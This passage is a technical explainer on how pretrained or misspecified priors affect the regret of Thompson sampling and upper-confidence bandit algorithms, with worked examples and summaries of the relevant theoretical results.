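$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty}\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{p_n}-1\right]$$

With a Beta(4,16) prior for B, the sum is a little over 5,000, which gives a regret of a little over 500. With a uniform prior, the sum is about 70 and the regret about 7. The biased prior makes the regret more than seventy times as large, but still finite.

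### If the prior is right

The best-known guarantees for Thompson sampling concern Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over the same prior that the agent uses. *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Bubeck and Liu, 2013) proves that with $K$ arms and rewards between 0 and 1, this regret is at most $14\sqrt{KT}$ over $T$ rounds, for every prior. For some priors, every algorithm has a regret of at least $\sqrt{KT}/20$, so the bound is optimal up to a constant factor.

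The proof starts from the fact that, given the data so far, the sampled hypothesis and the truth have the same distribution. Let $U_j$ be any upper bound on the mean of arm $j$ that one can calculate from the data. The arm that is truly best and the arm that the agent pulls then have the same expected upper bound. Writing $\mu^*$ for the highest mean, the expected loss in a round is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu^*-\mu_{\text{pulled}}]=\mathbb{E}[\mu^*-U_{\text{best}}]+\mathbb{E}[U_{\text{pulled}}-\mu_{\text{pulled}}]$$

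The first term is small if the upper bound rarely falls below the true mean. The second shrinks as the agent collects data on the arms it pulls. Only the proof uses $U_j$; the agent never calculates it. If the prior is wrong, the sample and the truth no longer have the same distribution, and the argument fails at its first step.

A more confident prior gives a smaller bound on Bayesian regret. Cai and colleagues build on a bound of $\sqrt{KTH/2}$ that Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy published in 2016, where $H$ is the entropy, in nats, of the prior distribution over which arm is best. In the two-arm example, the prior gives B a 0.2% chance of being best, so $H$ is only about 0.016. Over 1,000 rounds, the regret expected under the prior is therefore at most about 4, but the actual regret, with B's mean at 0.6, is close to 100.

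A confident prior can greatly reduce regret when the confidence is justified. Bubeck and Liu study an agent that knows the means of two arms but not which arm has which mean. Thompson sampling then has a regret of at most $\Delta+578/\Delta$ however long it plays, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the means. The regret of standard upper-confidence algorithms keeps growing because they don't use this knowledge. The constant in the bound is loose, though. For a gap of 0.1, the bound is about 5,800, which is informative only after about 58,000 rounds.

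### Diffuse priors in a fixed environment

Other results hold for any true environment, but they fix the prior. Agrawal and Goyal (2012), in *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, assume a uniform Beta(1,1) prior for every arm. For any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, they prove that frequentist regret is at most

$$(1+\varepsilon)\sum_{j:\,\Delta_j>0}\frac{\Delta_j\ln T}{d(\mu_j,\mu^*)}+O\!\left(\frac{K}{\varepsilon^2}\right)$$

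where $\Delta_j$ is the gap between arm $j$ and the best arm, and $d(\mu_j,\mu^*)$ is the KL divergence of the best arm's rewards from arm $j$'s. With two unknown arms whose means are 0.5 and 0.6, the leading term is about $4.9\ln T$, or 45 after 10,000 rounds. This matches the lower bound of Lai and Robbins. Their earlier paper, *Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (2011), had a bound for two arms with an extra term of order $1/\Delta^3$, and $1/\Delta^3$ is 1,000 for this gap.

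Agrawal and Goyal also prove that Thompson sampling with a uniform prior has regret of order at most $\sqrt{KT\ln T}$. This bound doesn't depend on the gaps, so it holds even in the hardest environment at each horizon.

The proof depends on the same waiting times as the two-arm example. Agrawal and Goyal bound the average wait, $E[1/p]$, where $p$ is the probability that the best arm's draw exceeds a threshold below its true mean. With a uniform prior and a threshold 0.1 below the mean, the average wait is at most 31 rounds for each of the arm's first 80 pulls, and the bound then falls towards one round. Under Beta(4,16), the first wait averages 452 rounds, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to an informative prior.

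Even a choice between standard uninformative priors can matter. Honda and Takemura (2013), in *Optimality of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Bandits Depends on Priors*, study normally distributed rewards when the agent knows neither the mean nor the variance of an arm. They compare priors with density proportional to

$$(\sigma^2)^{-1-\alpha}$$

where a smaller $\alpha$ puts more weight on large variances. If $\alpha$ is negative, which includes the prior that is uniform in the variance, Thompson sampling achieves the best possible logarithmic regret. Two popular formal rules for choosing an uninformative prior give $\alpha=0$ (the reference prior) and $\alpha=1/2$ (the Jeffreys prior). Neither achieves the best possible regret, and under the Jeffreys prior regret grows like a power of $T$.

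The trouble can start when the agent pulls the best arm twice and gets two low, nearly equal rewards. It infers that the arm has a low mean and very little noise, so it hardly ever draws a value high enough to try the arm again. A prior with more weight on large variances gives more probability to the arm being noisy and the two rewards being unlucky. Under the Jeffreys prior, the probability that the agent goes more than $T$ rounds before trying the arm again is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$. Each such run has regret proportional to $T$, so these runs alone add order $\sqrt{T}$ to the expected regret.

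Honda and Takemura point out that a few disastrous runs produce nearly all of this regret and the method does well in the rest. They call the uninformative priors "risky" rather than bad. For yes-or-no rewards, the uniform and Jeffreys priors are both asymptotically optimal, so this problem arises only when the agent also has to learn how noisy an arm is.

### When the truth has a low prior probability

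A bound on regret averaged over the prior also gives a crude bound for any single environment. Regret is never negative, so an environment with prior probability $p$ has at most $1/p$ times the average regret. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, determine how regret depends on $p$ and the horizon $T$, up to constant factors, for two arms and two hypotheses.

Their analysis rests on a property of Bayes' rule. Let $\pi_t$ be the posterior probability of the true hypothesis $\theta^*$. Then $1/\pi_t$ is a martingale, which means that its expected next value always equals its current value. To see this, suppose the agent pulls an arm and observes $x$. Write $\ell_\eta(x)$ for the probability of $x$ under hypothesis $\eta$ and $\pi_t(\eta)$ for that hypothesis's current probability. Bayes' rule gives

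$$\frac{1}{\pi_{t+1}}=\frac{\sum_\eta \pi_t(\eta)\,\ell_\eta(x)}{\pi_t\,\ell_{\theta^*}(x)}$$

The observation $x$ occurs with probability $\ell_{\theta^*}(x)$, so taking the expectation cancels that factor in the denominator:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{t+1}}\right]=\frac{1}{\pi_t}\sum_\eta \pi_t(\eta)\sum_x \ell_\eta(x)=\frac{1}{\pi_t}$$

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible observations sum to one under every hypothesis, whichever arm the agent pulled.

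For example, suppose A's mean reward is known to be 0.5, and B's is either 0.6 or 0.4. The true value is 0.6, but the agent gives it a prior probability of only 0.01. Thompson sampling pulls B with probability $\pi_t$, the current posterior probability of the true value, so the average wait for the first pull is 100 rounds. A success, which has probability 0.6, cuts the next average wait to 67 rounds, and a failure raises it to 149.5. Weighted by their probabilities, these two waits average 100 rounds. By the martingale property, the average wait before the tenth or fiftieth pull is also 100 rounds.

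In most runs, the wait shrinks until the agent pulls B nearly every round, but a few unlucky runs, with waits of thousands of rounds or more, keep the average up. The martingale property also limits how common such runs are, since the probability that the posterior on the truth ever falls to $b$ is at most $b/p$. With a prior of 0.01, the posterior on the truth drops to 0.001 in at most one run in ten.

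The Beta(4,16) prior does less harm than a prior with only two hypotheses. Its average waits fall from 452 rounds to 412, then 375, and keep falling. After a run of failures, the posterior still gives some probability to values just above 0.5, which fit the failures much better than 0.6 does. An agent with only two hypotheses gives those values no probability.

Liu and Li prove that, if no single observation can shift the odds by more than a fixed factor, frequentist regret is

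$$R_T=O\!\left(\sqrt{T/p}\right)\ \text{ for small } p,\qquad R_T=O\!\left(\sqrt{(1-p)\,T}\right)\ \text{ for } p \text{ near } 1$$

They also construct problems that reach both rates. In the one for a poor prior, arm 1 has mean reward $\tfrac12+\Delta$ under the true hypothesis and $\tfrac12-\Delta$ under the rival, while arm 2 has mean reward $\tfrac12$ under both. Only arm 1 can distinguish the hypotheses, but an agent that favors the rival usually pulls arm 2, which leaves its posterior unchanged.

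Compare how fast the belief $\pi$ grows with and without free data. One observation of arm 1 raises $\pi$ by about $16\Delta^2\pi$ on average while $\pi$ is small. If the agent sees arm 1 every round, $\pi$ grows by a constant percentage per round, so the time it takes to believe the truth is proportional to $\ln(1/p)$. Thompson sampling sees arm 1 only with probability $\pi$, so the average increase per round is $16\Delta^2\pi^2$. At that rate, the time it takes for $\pi$ just to double from its starting value is about

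$$\frac{1}{16\,\Delta^2\,p}$$

The agent loses about $\Delta$ in each of these rounds, so its regret is of order $1/(\Delta p)$. The regret also can't exceed $\Delta T$, the loss from never pulling arm 1. It is largest when these two quantities are about equal, which happens at a gap of order $1/\sqrt{pT}$. The regret is then of order $\sqrt{T/p}$.

With $T=10{,}000$ and $p=0.01$, Liu and Li's construction has a gap of 0.035. A passive observer would need about 460 observations of arm 1 to reach even odds that it is the better arm. Thompson sampling initially pulls arm 1 once in 100 rounds. At that rate it would pull the arm only about 100 times over the whole horizon, so it loses most of the 354 in reward that it would lose by never pulling arm 1.

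The theorem's constants are too loose to give such numbers. In this case the lower bound on regret is about 4 and the upper bound is over a million, far more than the largest possible regret over 10,000 rounds. The theorem does establish how regret scales with $T$ and $p$.

A small $p$ does not always mean high regret. If an agent has a uniform prior over a fine grid of possible means for ten arms, the true set of means has a tiny prior probability. Thompson sampling still does well because many neighbouring hypotheses have the same best arm and every arm gets tried. Liu and Li's hard case lacks this structure. They conjecture that the same rates hold as upper bounds for more than two hypotheses, but do not prove it.

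### Small errors over short horizons

A prior learned from past tasks is usually somewhat wrong about everything, which is a different problem from a single true hypothesis with low probability. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, suppose that each task is a draw from a true prior, while the agent uses an assumed prior at a total variation distance of $\varepsilon$ from it. Over a horizon of $H$ rounds, the agent's expected reward differs from that of Thompson sampling with the true prior by at most

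$$2H^2\varepsilon B$$

where $B$ is the largest possible gap between the best and worst arms. The bound doesn't depend on the number of arms or on the shape of either prior.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove it by coupling, which means running two agents side by side on the same task with shared randomness so that they act alike as often as possible. One agent uses the true prior and the other the assumed one:

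1. While the two agents have the same history, their posteriors differ by at most $2\varepsilon$ on average, in total variation.
2. Shared randomness can then make both agents draw the same hypothesis, and so pull the same arm, except with a probability of about $2\varepsilon$ in each round.
3. Over $H$ rounds, the two histories diverge with probability at most $2H\varepsilon$.
4. Once they diverge, the loss is at most $B$ per round, or $HB$ in total.

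Multiplying the last two numbers gives the bound. The argument requires an algorithm whose actions change only slightly when its posterior changes slightly. Thompson sampling meets this requirement because it acts on a single draw from the posterior. The requirement rules out an algorithm that pulls an arm whenever the prior gives it any chance of being best, since a tiny change in the prior can change all of its actions. Simchowitz and colleagues also analyse a more optimistic variant that takes $k$ draws and pulls the arm with the highest value among them, and its bound is $k$ times as large.

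With $H=20$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $B=1$, the bound allows a loss of 8 out of a possible 20. For $H \ge 50$, it allows the maximum possible loss, so it provides no information. The bound is useful for tasks with only a few rounds, such as recommending articles to a new visitor who may soon leave.

The $H^2$ is unavoidable in the worst case. Simchowitz and colleagues construct priors for which the loss is close to $H^2\varepsilon/2$, provided that there are far more arms than rounds. A simple case shows how such a loss can arise. Suppose that the true prior gives probability $\varepsilon$ to arm 0 being best. Otherwise arm 0 pays little, but its reward reveals which of a huge number of other arms is best. An agent with the true prior pulls arm 0 with probability about $\varepsilon$ per round, so by round $h$ it has found the answer with probability about $h\varepsilon$, and it earns up to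 1 more per round from then on. The total gain is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}h\varepsilon\approx \frac{H^2\varepsilon}{2}$$

An agent whose prior leaves out that one hypothesis never pulls arm 0 and misses the whole gain.

This doesn't contradict the bounds of order $\sqrt{KT}$. When there are more arms than rounds, $\sqrt{KT}$ is larger than $T$, so any algorithm satisfies those bounds.

### A loss per round that does not shrink

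Cai and colleagues measure the error in a pretrained prior by KL divergence. When the prior is the only thing wrong with their sequence model, regret per round is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{K\ln K}{2T}}+\sqrt{\frac{K\cdot \mathrm{KL}}{2}}$$

where KL is the divergence, for one arm, of the assumed prior from the true one. The bound treats arms as independent, and it averages over tasks drawn from the true prior.

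The first term is the ordinary Bayesian guarantee for an imaginary world in which the agent's assumed prior is correct. The second term covers the difference between that world and the real one. The two worlds differ only in how they generate the arms' mean rewards, so the KL divergence between their distributions over complete tables of outcomes is at most $K$ times the KL divergence between the priors, whatever the horizon. Pinsker's inequality turns this into a bound on the difference in average reward.

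With $K=10$, $T=10{,}000$ and a KL divergence of 0.001, the first term is 0.034 and the second is 0.071. This divergence is so small that even the exact mean rewards of a thousand past arms would provide only about one nat of evidence against the assumed prior. But only the first term shrinks as the horizon grows. The terms are equal at $T=\ln K/\mathrm{KL}$, about 2,300 rounds here, and after that the prior's error makes up most of the bound.

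The bound is useless when the prior is badly biased. Suppose the means of arms like B actually follow Beta(12,8), with an average of 0.6, while the agent assumes Beta(4,16). The KL divergence is then about 7.1, and the penalty is greater than 1, the most an agent can lose per round.

Cai and colleagues give an example in which a biased prior causes a constant loss per round. Each arm is equally likely to be safe or risky. Safe arms have a mean reward of 0.5, which the agent knows. Risky arms are equally likely to have a mean of 0.75 or 0.25, but the assumed prior gives 0.75 a probability of only $1/T^2$. With ten arms and 1,000 rounds, the agent has at most a 1% chance of ever trying a risky arm. In 94% of tasks, at least one risky arm has a mean of 0.75, and the agent then loses 0.25 in nearly every round. The penalty in the bound is above 1 here, so the example shows that the loss can persist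 but doesn't test how accurately the formula measures it.

The penalty in Simchowitz and colleagues' bound grows with the horizon, even per round, while the penalty in Cai and colleagues' bound is constant. The first bound measures the prior's error by total variation distance and the second by KL divergence. If the assumed prior leaves out a hypothesis with true probability $\varepsilon$, the total variation distance can be as small as $\varepsilon$, but the KL divergence is infinite. Cai and colleagues' bound therefore gives no guarantee for the kind of error that makes the loss grow as $H^2$. If the assumed prior keeps reasonable probability on everything that occurs in the true one, the KL bound is usually more informative at long horizons.

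The same paper explains why anyone would accept these risks. If the prior is right, an arm whose chance of being best is below $1/T$ gets less than one pull on average. Cai and colleagues call this screening. If $S$ is the expected number of arms that remain above the threshold, regret per round is at most

$$\frac{K-S}{T}+\sqrt{\frac{S\ln K}{2T}}$$

With 1,000 candidate articles and 10,000 visits, the bound is 0.16 if a text model narrows the candidates to ten plausible articles, and 0.59 without that screening. A site with that many candidates can't test each one properly, so it has to rely partly on its prior.

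By the same mechanism, the agent screens out arm B at any horizon shorter than 452 rounds, because the arm's prior chance of being best is 1 in 452.

### Fixed environments and worst cases

These results can seem inconsistent about whether a prior's effect on payoffs fades over time. In the two-arm example it does. The agent's total regret is a little over 500 however long it plays, so its loss per round falls to about 0.0005 after a million rounds. Agrawal and Goyal's logarithmic bound also applies to a fixed environment and a growing horizon.

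Worst-case results let the environment or the prior change with the horizon. With a Beta(4,16) prior, the agent loses almost as much as it can over 1,000 rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, it would have time to recover from that prior, but not from Beta(8,32). For every horizon, some Beta prior with mean 0.2 is strong enough to keep Thompson sampling away from B until the end. Similarly, Liu and Li's rate of $\sqrt{T/p}$ grows only as $\sqrt{T}$ for a fixed $p$, but if $p$ is $1/T^3$, the formula gives $T^2$, which is more than the agent can lose.

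Which kind of result matters depends on how someone uses the pretrained prior. An agent that stays in one environment for years loses reward to a biased prior only at the start. A news site that uses the same prior for thousands of short-lived articles loses reward on each one, because it starts every article from that prior. Unless the site also updates the prior from article to article, its loss per visit stays constant as total visits grow.

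### The cost of a wide prior

Making the prior less confident costs something too, because a wide prior leaves the agent more to explore. Zhu, Duchi and Van Roy (2026), in *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit*, calculate this cost for problems where actions share information. Each action is a list of $d$ numbers, such as the features of a headline, and its expected reward is a weighted sum of them. The agent doesn't know the weights. Its prior for them is normal with covariance matrix $\Sigma_0$, and the rewards have normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If no action is longer than $r$ as a vector, Thompson sampling has a Bayesian regret of

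$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\sigma d\sqrt{T}+d\,r\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_0)}\right)$$

where $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, and the trace $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_0)$ is the sum of the prior variances of the weights.

The first term is the long-run regret from learning with noisy rewards, and the width of the prior affects it only logarithmically. The second is the regret from the early rounds, which doesn't grow with the horizon apart from logarithmic factors. A very poor action loses about $r\sqrt{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_0)}$, and the agent needs about $d$ rounds to get some information about all $d$ weights. After that, the noise determines how uncertain the agent is.

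Previous regret bounds multiplied the prior's width by $\sqrt{T}$, as if a wide prior kept adding regret throughout the run. With $d=10$, $r=1$, $\sigma=1$, a prior standard deviation of 10 for each weight, and 10,000 rounds, the earlier bound is about 31,600 and the new one is about 1,300, ignoring constants and logarithms. Start-up regret accounts for 316 of the new bound. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid start-up regret. For many covariance matrices, including those where every weight has the same variance, their lower bound matches the upper bound up to constants and logarithms.

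The analysis assumes that the true weights are drawn from the agent's prior, so it quantifies the regret that comes from real uncertainty about them. If a designer widens a pretrained prior as a precaution, the true weights are no longer drawn from the agent's prior, and the theorem doesn't apply.

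## What happens when no hypothesis in the prior is true?

The Beta(4,16) prior for arm B puts a very small but nonzero probability near the true mean of 0.6, so enough pulls of B always correct it. A prior can also leave out the truth. *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (Dai, Chen and Qian, 2026) calls a model misspecified if none of its hypotheses gives the right distribution of rewards for every arm. One cause is a prior with too narrow a range, such as one that stops at 0.4. Another is a likelihood of the wrong form, as when a news site assumes that a headline has a fixed click rate but the rate falls as the story ages. Spreading the prior over more fixed rates doesn't help, because all of them are wrong.

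### Passive data and the closest hypothesis

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out where beliefs go when the agent sees the same kind of data whatever it does. The posterior settles on the hypotheses closest to the truth in KL divergence. If $q$ is the true distribution of an observation $Y$, the average change in the log odds between two hypotheses is

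$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{p(Y\mid H_1)}{p(Y\mid H_2)}\right]=\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,H_2)-\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,H_1)$$

The hypothesis with the smallest divergence therefore gains probability relative to all the others, even though it is wrong. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) gives a modern proof that the posterior probability of every hypothesis that fits clearly worse than the best one shrinks exponentially. In its example, a coin is fair but the agent considers only four probabilities of heads: 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The posterior converges to 0.6, and the prior weights on the four values affect only how long this takes. After 100 tosses, the odds for 0.6 over 0.3 have typically grown by a factor of about 800.

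The closest hypothesis in KL divergence can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a headline's true click rate is 1.5% and the agent considers only 0.5% and 2.6%. The posterior converges to 2.6%, which has a KL divergence of 0.0028, compared with 0.0065 for 0.5%, even though 0.5% is slightly nearer to the true rate. If another headline is known to get 2%, the agent ends up preferring the first headline, which is worse. It would have chosen correctly if it had believed 0.5%.

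Beliefs may never settle if two hypotheses fit the truth equally well. When the coin is fair and the only candidates are 0.25 and 0.75, each toss multiplies or divides the odds by three. The log odds follow a random walk with no drift, so the agent swings forever between being nearly certain of one value and nearly certain of the other. Berk gave an example of this kind. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the convergence result to models with infinitely many parameters, under conditions on the size of the model and on the prior probability near the best fit.

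### When the best fit depends on the agent's actions

For an agent that acts, the data depend on what it does, so the closest hypothesis does too. Esponda and Pouzo handle this with an equilibrium concept that they introduced in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014). A pattern of behaviour is a Berk–Nash equilibrium if some belief meets two conditions:

1. Every action the agent takes is optimal under the belief.
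2. The belief gives probability only to the hypotheses that best fit, in KL divergence, the data those actions produce.

If the agent's actions converge, they converge to such an equilibrium.

One of their examples is an overconfident worker. Average output is (ability + effort) × $\theta$, where $\theta$ is the unknown return to effort. Suppose that ability is 1, the worker is certain that it is 2, the true $\theta$ is 1, and an effort of $a$ costs $a^2/2$. The best effort equals $\theta$, which is 1. At that effort average output is 2, but the worker expects $3\theta$ and so concludes that $\theta$ is 2/3. The worker then cuts effort to 2/3, which lowers output and leads to an estimate of 0.625 and a further cut. Effort converges to about 0.618, where the worker predicts average output exactly and has no reason to change.

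Some problems have no equilibrium with a single action. In another of their examples, which follows a 1991 paper by Yaw Nyarko, a monopolist sells 34 units on average at a price of 2, and 2 units at a price of 10. It assumes a straight demand curve but rules out the one that passes through both points. If it charges only 2, its best-fitting curve predicts revenue of 100 at a price of 10, compared with 68 at 2. If it then charges only 10, every curve that fits the resulting sales predicts more revenue at 2. The price therefore never settles, but if the frequencies of the two prices do, the monopolist charges 10 in one round out of 36.

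### Three regimes under Thompson sampling

Dai and colleagues study Thompson sampling with two arms, two wrong models and normally distributed rewards. In the examples here the noise has variance 1, model v predicts mean rewards of (1, 0) for arms 1 and 2, and model g predicts (0, 1). An agent that draws v pulls arm 1, and an agent that draws g pulls arm 2. Let $\pi$ be the posterior probability of v. Each pull changes the log odds of v against g, and the average change from pulling arm $i$, whose true mean is $\mu_i$, is

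$$\Delta_i=(v_i-g_i)\left(\mu_i-\frac{v_i+g_i}{2}\right)$$

Here this gives $\Delta_1=\mu_1-0.5$ and $\Delta_2=0.5-\mu_2$. A positive $\Delta_i$ means that v fits the rewards from arm $i$ better than g does. The signs of the two drifts determine what happens in the long run:

| Regime | Drifts | Beliefs | Average loss per round | Lasting effect of the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | $\Delta_1>0>\Delta_2$ | Settle on v or on g, by chance | Zero or the whole gap between the arms | Changes the probability of each outcome |
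| Uniform dominance | Same sign | Settle on the model that fits both arms better | Zero if that model picks the better arm, otherwise the whole gap | None |
| Self-defeating | $\Delta_1<0<\Delta_2$ | Never settle | The gap times the share of pulls on the worse arm | None |

If both models pick the same arm, the agent pulls it in every round, whatever its posterior. Its regret per round is zero if that arm is the best one and the full gap if it isn't.

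In the self-confirming case, the true means are, for example, 0.6 and 0.8, so the drifts are +0.1 on arm 1 and −0.3 on arm 2. Arm 1's mean reward is closer to v's prediction of 1 than to g's prediction of 0, so pulling it tends to raise the probability of v, which makes the agent pull it more often. Pulling arm 2 tends to raise the probability of g, which makes the agent pull arm 2 more often. Dai and colleagues prove that the posterior probability of v converges to 0 or 1 with certainty. If it converges to 1, the agent pulls arm 1 forever and loses 0.2 in expected reward per round relative to arm 2.

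The average drift per round is $0.1\pi-0.3(1-\pi)$, which is zero at $\pi=0.75$. The belief in v tends to grow above this threshold and shrink below it. Dai and colleagues use the same formula for the probability of ending on arm 1 in their regret results, but the threshold is not that probability, which depends on the starting belief according to their convergence theorem. If we approximate the log odds by a continuous random walk, the probability of ending on arm 1 equals the probability that a draw from Beta(0.6, 0.2) falls below the agent's initial $\pi$. This is about 2% when the agent starts 1% sure of v, 23% when it starts at 50%, and 66% when it starts at 99%.

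The prior permanently affects payoffs here, even though Thompson sampling keeps drawing at random and both models start with positive probability. The guarantee that Leike and colleagues proved for general environments doesn't apply, because it requires the true environment to have positive prior probability.

**Uniform dominance.** If the true means are 0.7 and 0.2, both drifts are positive, so the agent converges to v from any starting belief strictly between 0 and 1, and v picks the better arm. But a model that fits better on both arms can still pick the worse one. If v instead predicts (0.6, 0.5), g still predicts (0, 1), and the true means are 0.6 and 0.7, then v is closer to the truth on each arm but ranks them wrongly. The agent ends up on arm 1 and loses 0.1 a round. The agent's reward depends less on the size of each model's errors than on whether those errors reverse the ranking.

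**Self-defeating.** Go back to the original predictions and let the true means be 0.3 and 0. The drifts are −0.2 on arm 1 and +0.5 on arm 2. Model v predicts that arm 1 will pay 1, but it pays 0.3, which is nearer to g's prediction. As belief in g grows, the agent switches to arm 2. That arm pays 0, exactly as v predicts, and belief in v recovers. The belief never converges, but its distribution does. For the log odds to stay in balance, the average drift must be zero. If $x$ is the long-run share of pulls on arm 1,

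$$-0.2\,x+0.5\,(1-x)=0,\qquad x=\tfrac57$$

The agent pulls arm 2 in the remaining 2/7 of rounds and loses 0.3 each time, so it loses an average of about 0.086 per round indefinitely. High confidence doesn't mean that it has finished learning. By the same continuous approximation, its posterior puts more than 99% probability on v in about a sixth of all rounds, but always shifts away from v later.

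Thompson sampling's random draws don't cause this loss, since a greedy agent would also switch back and forth, and the same balance condition would give the same 5/7. To avoid the loss, the agent would need a better set of hypotheses, or a rule that detects that arm 1 keeps yielding 0.3 when neither model allows it. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, so two models that both fit badly can still have similar posterior probabilities.

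Dai and colleagues apply the classification to a firm that chooses between two prices. The firm considers two demand curves, one for high demand and one for low, and both have the same wrong slope. If it overestimates how strongly customers react to price, it always settles on one price, possibly the wrong one. If it underestimates the reaction, its prices can cycle forever. At the high price, it sells less than either curve predicts, which favors the low-demand curve and pushes it toward the low price. At the low price, it sells more than either curve predicts, which pushes it back toward the high price.

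### More than two models

With many candidate models, Dai and colleagues track the log odds of each model against a reference model. Playing a given model's preferred arm moves these log odds in a fixed average direction, and the drift at any moment is the average of these directions, weighted by the agent's current beliefs. If no weighting makes the directions cancel, the agent eventually rules out at least one model, and the same analysis then applies to the models that remain. The agent may always settle on the same model, settle on one that depends on chance, or keep switching among a few forever. The paper gives sufficient conditions for these outcomes, but they don't cover every case.

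Endless switching among all the models becomes unlikely as their number grows. If the directions are random and symmetric, the probability that they can cancel is $2^{1-m}$ for $m$ models, which is 1 in 2 for two models and 1 in 512 for ten. The agent may still earn a low reward, because it may settle on a model that picks a poor arm.

### Tempered posteriors

One proposed remedy is to trust the likelihood less. A tempered posterior raises it to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

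$$p_\lambda(\theta\mid Y_{1:n})\ \propto\ p(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(Y_i\mid\theta)^{\lambda}$$

Each observation then counts as only $\lambda$ of an observation. This has the unwanted effect of strengthening the pretrained prior relative to the data. With $\lambda=0.5$, the agent needs 120 observations instead of 60 to override the Beta(4,16) prior for arm B.

The best evidence for tempering comes from regression. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated data whose noise level varied and fitted a model that assumed constant noise. As the sample grew, the standard posterior moved to increasingly complicated models instead of settling on a good one. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses the tempering power from the data. It tended to pick small powers when the standard posterior failed to concentrate, with encouraging results.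 *Robust Bayesian Optimization via Tempered Posteriors* (2026) applies tempering to sequential choice and analyzes regret for one family of methods.

Tempering can also help for a reason unrelated to misspecification. Jaiswal, Pati and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling*, study rewards that depend on $d$ unknown weights. Earlier proofs for Thompson sampling in this setting artificially widened the posterior, and the paper shows that tempering is equivalent to this widening. With $\lambda$ proportional to $1/d$, regret is at most of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}\log T$, whereas their bound for a fixed power grows exponentially with $d$. But they assume that the true reward distribution belongs to the model, so the result doesn't show that tempering helps when the model is wrong.

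The case against tempering is that it doesn't change which hypothesis is closest to the truth. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, note that tempering with a fixed power changes the posterior's variance in large samples but not its mean. McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, prove that its effect on predictions vanishes as data accumulate, even if the model is wrong, because once the posterior has concentrated, every power gives nearly the same predictions as the best-fitting hypothesis. Tempering can still improve predictions in small samples, they find. Thompson sampling also depends on the width of the posterior, so tempering can affect how much an agent explores long after the agent's predictions have stopped changing.

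Choosing the power from data can also go wrong. Ray and colleagues tested several tuning methods on a regression that omitted a relevant variable. The power chosen by SafeBayes approached a constant, but Bayesian cross-validation, which scores each power by how well it predicts held-out observations, chose powers that fell roughly in proportion to $1/n$. With such powers, the data count as about the same number of observations however many arrive, so the prior's influence on the agent's beliefs never fades.

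Tempering doesn't fix Thompson sampling in either bad regime above, because it multiplies both drifts by $\lambda$ and so leaves their signs unchanged. In the self-defeating example, the belief swings less, but the agent still pulls arm 1 in 5/7 of rounds and loses 0.086 a round. In the self-confirming example, tempering shrinks the random steps along with the drifts, so the belief follows the average drift more closely. With $\lambda=0.1$, an agent that starts 50% sure of v locks on to the worse arm in about 6% of runs instead of 23%. An agent that starts 90% sure of v does so in about 85% of runs instead of 46%, because the much weaker noise is less likely to push it off the wrong model.

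## How do upper-confidence methods use a prior, and how do they compare with Thompson sampling?

UCB1 estimates each arm's value only from that arm's own results, so a pretrained model can neither improve nor worsen its choices. An upper-confidence rule can use prior knowledge by counting offline data as if the agent had collected them, by ranking arms by a high quantile of the posterior instead of adding a confidence bonus, or by scaling the bonus by the probability that a trained network gives each action.

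### Counting offline data as pulls

Suppose that a log, or a prior of the same strength, is worth $s$ observations of an arm with an average reward of $m$. If the agent has since pulled the arm $n$ times and seen $k$ successes, it can use the UCB1 formula with the two sets of counts added together:

$$\frac{sm+k}{s+n}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{s+n}}$$

*Multi-armed Bandit Problems with History* (2012) proposes three algorithms that start from logged rewards, and proves that a logarithmic amount of logged data can reduce regret from logarithmic to constant in the number of rounds $T$. Under UCB1, the agent stops pulling an arm that is worse than the best by $\Delta$ once the arm's confidence margin falls below $\Delta$, which takes about $2\ln T/\Delta^2$ observations. For a gap of 0.3 and 1,000 rounds, that is about 153 observations, and the agent doesn't need to collect any that are already in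 the log.

In the two-arm example, the prior for B counts as 20 pulls with 4 successes. After 10 rounds, B's index would be

$$0.2+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 10}{20}}\approx 0.68$$

which is well above A's known 0.5. In fact it passes 0.5 after only three rounds. In an average run it then stays above 0.5, so the agent loses almost nothing. Thompson sampling, by contrast, takes 452 rounds on average to try B once.

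This boldness wastes many pulls when the prior is right. If B's mean reward really were 0.2, UCB1 with the 20 counted samples would still pull it about 133 times in 1,000 rounds and lose about 40 in reward compared with always pulling A, while Thompson sampling would pull it about twice and lose less than 1. Under Beta(4,16), 99.8% of arms like B are worse than A, so UCB1 recovers quickly in the two-arm example by running a test that is almost certainly useless under the prior.

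A larger log effectively stops the method from exploring B. With 2,000 counted samples averaging 0.2, B's index reaches 0.5 only when $\ln t=90$, and no agent will run for $e^{90}$ rounds.

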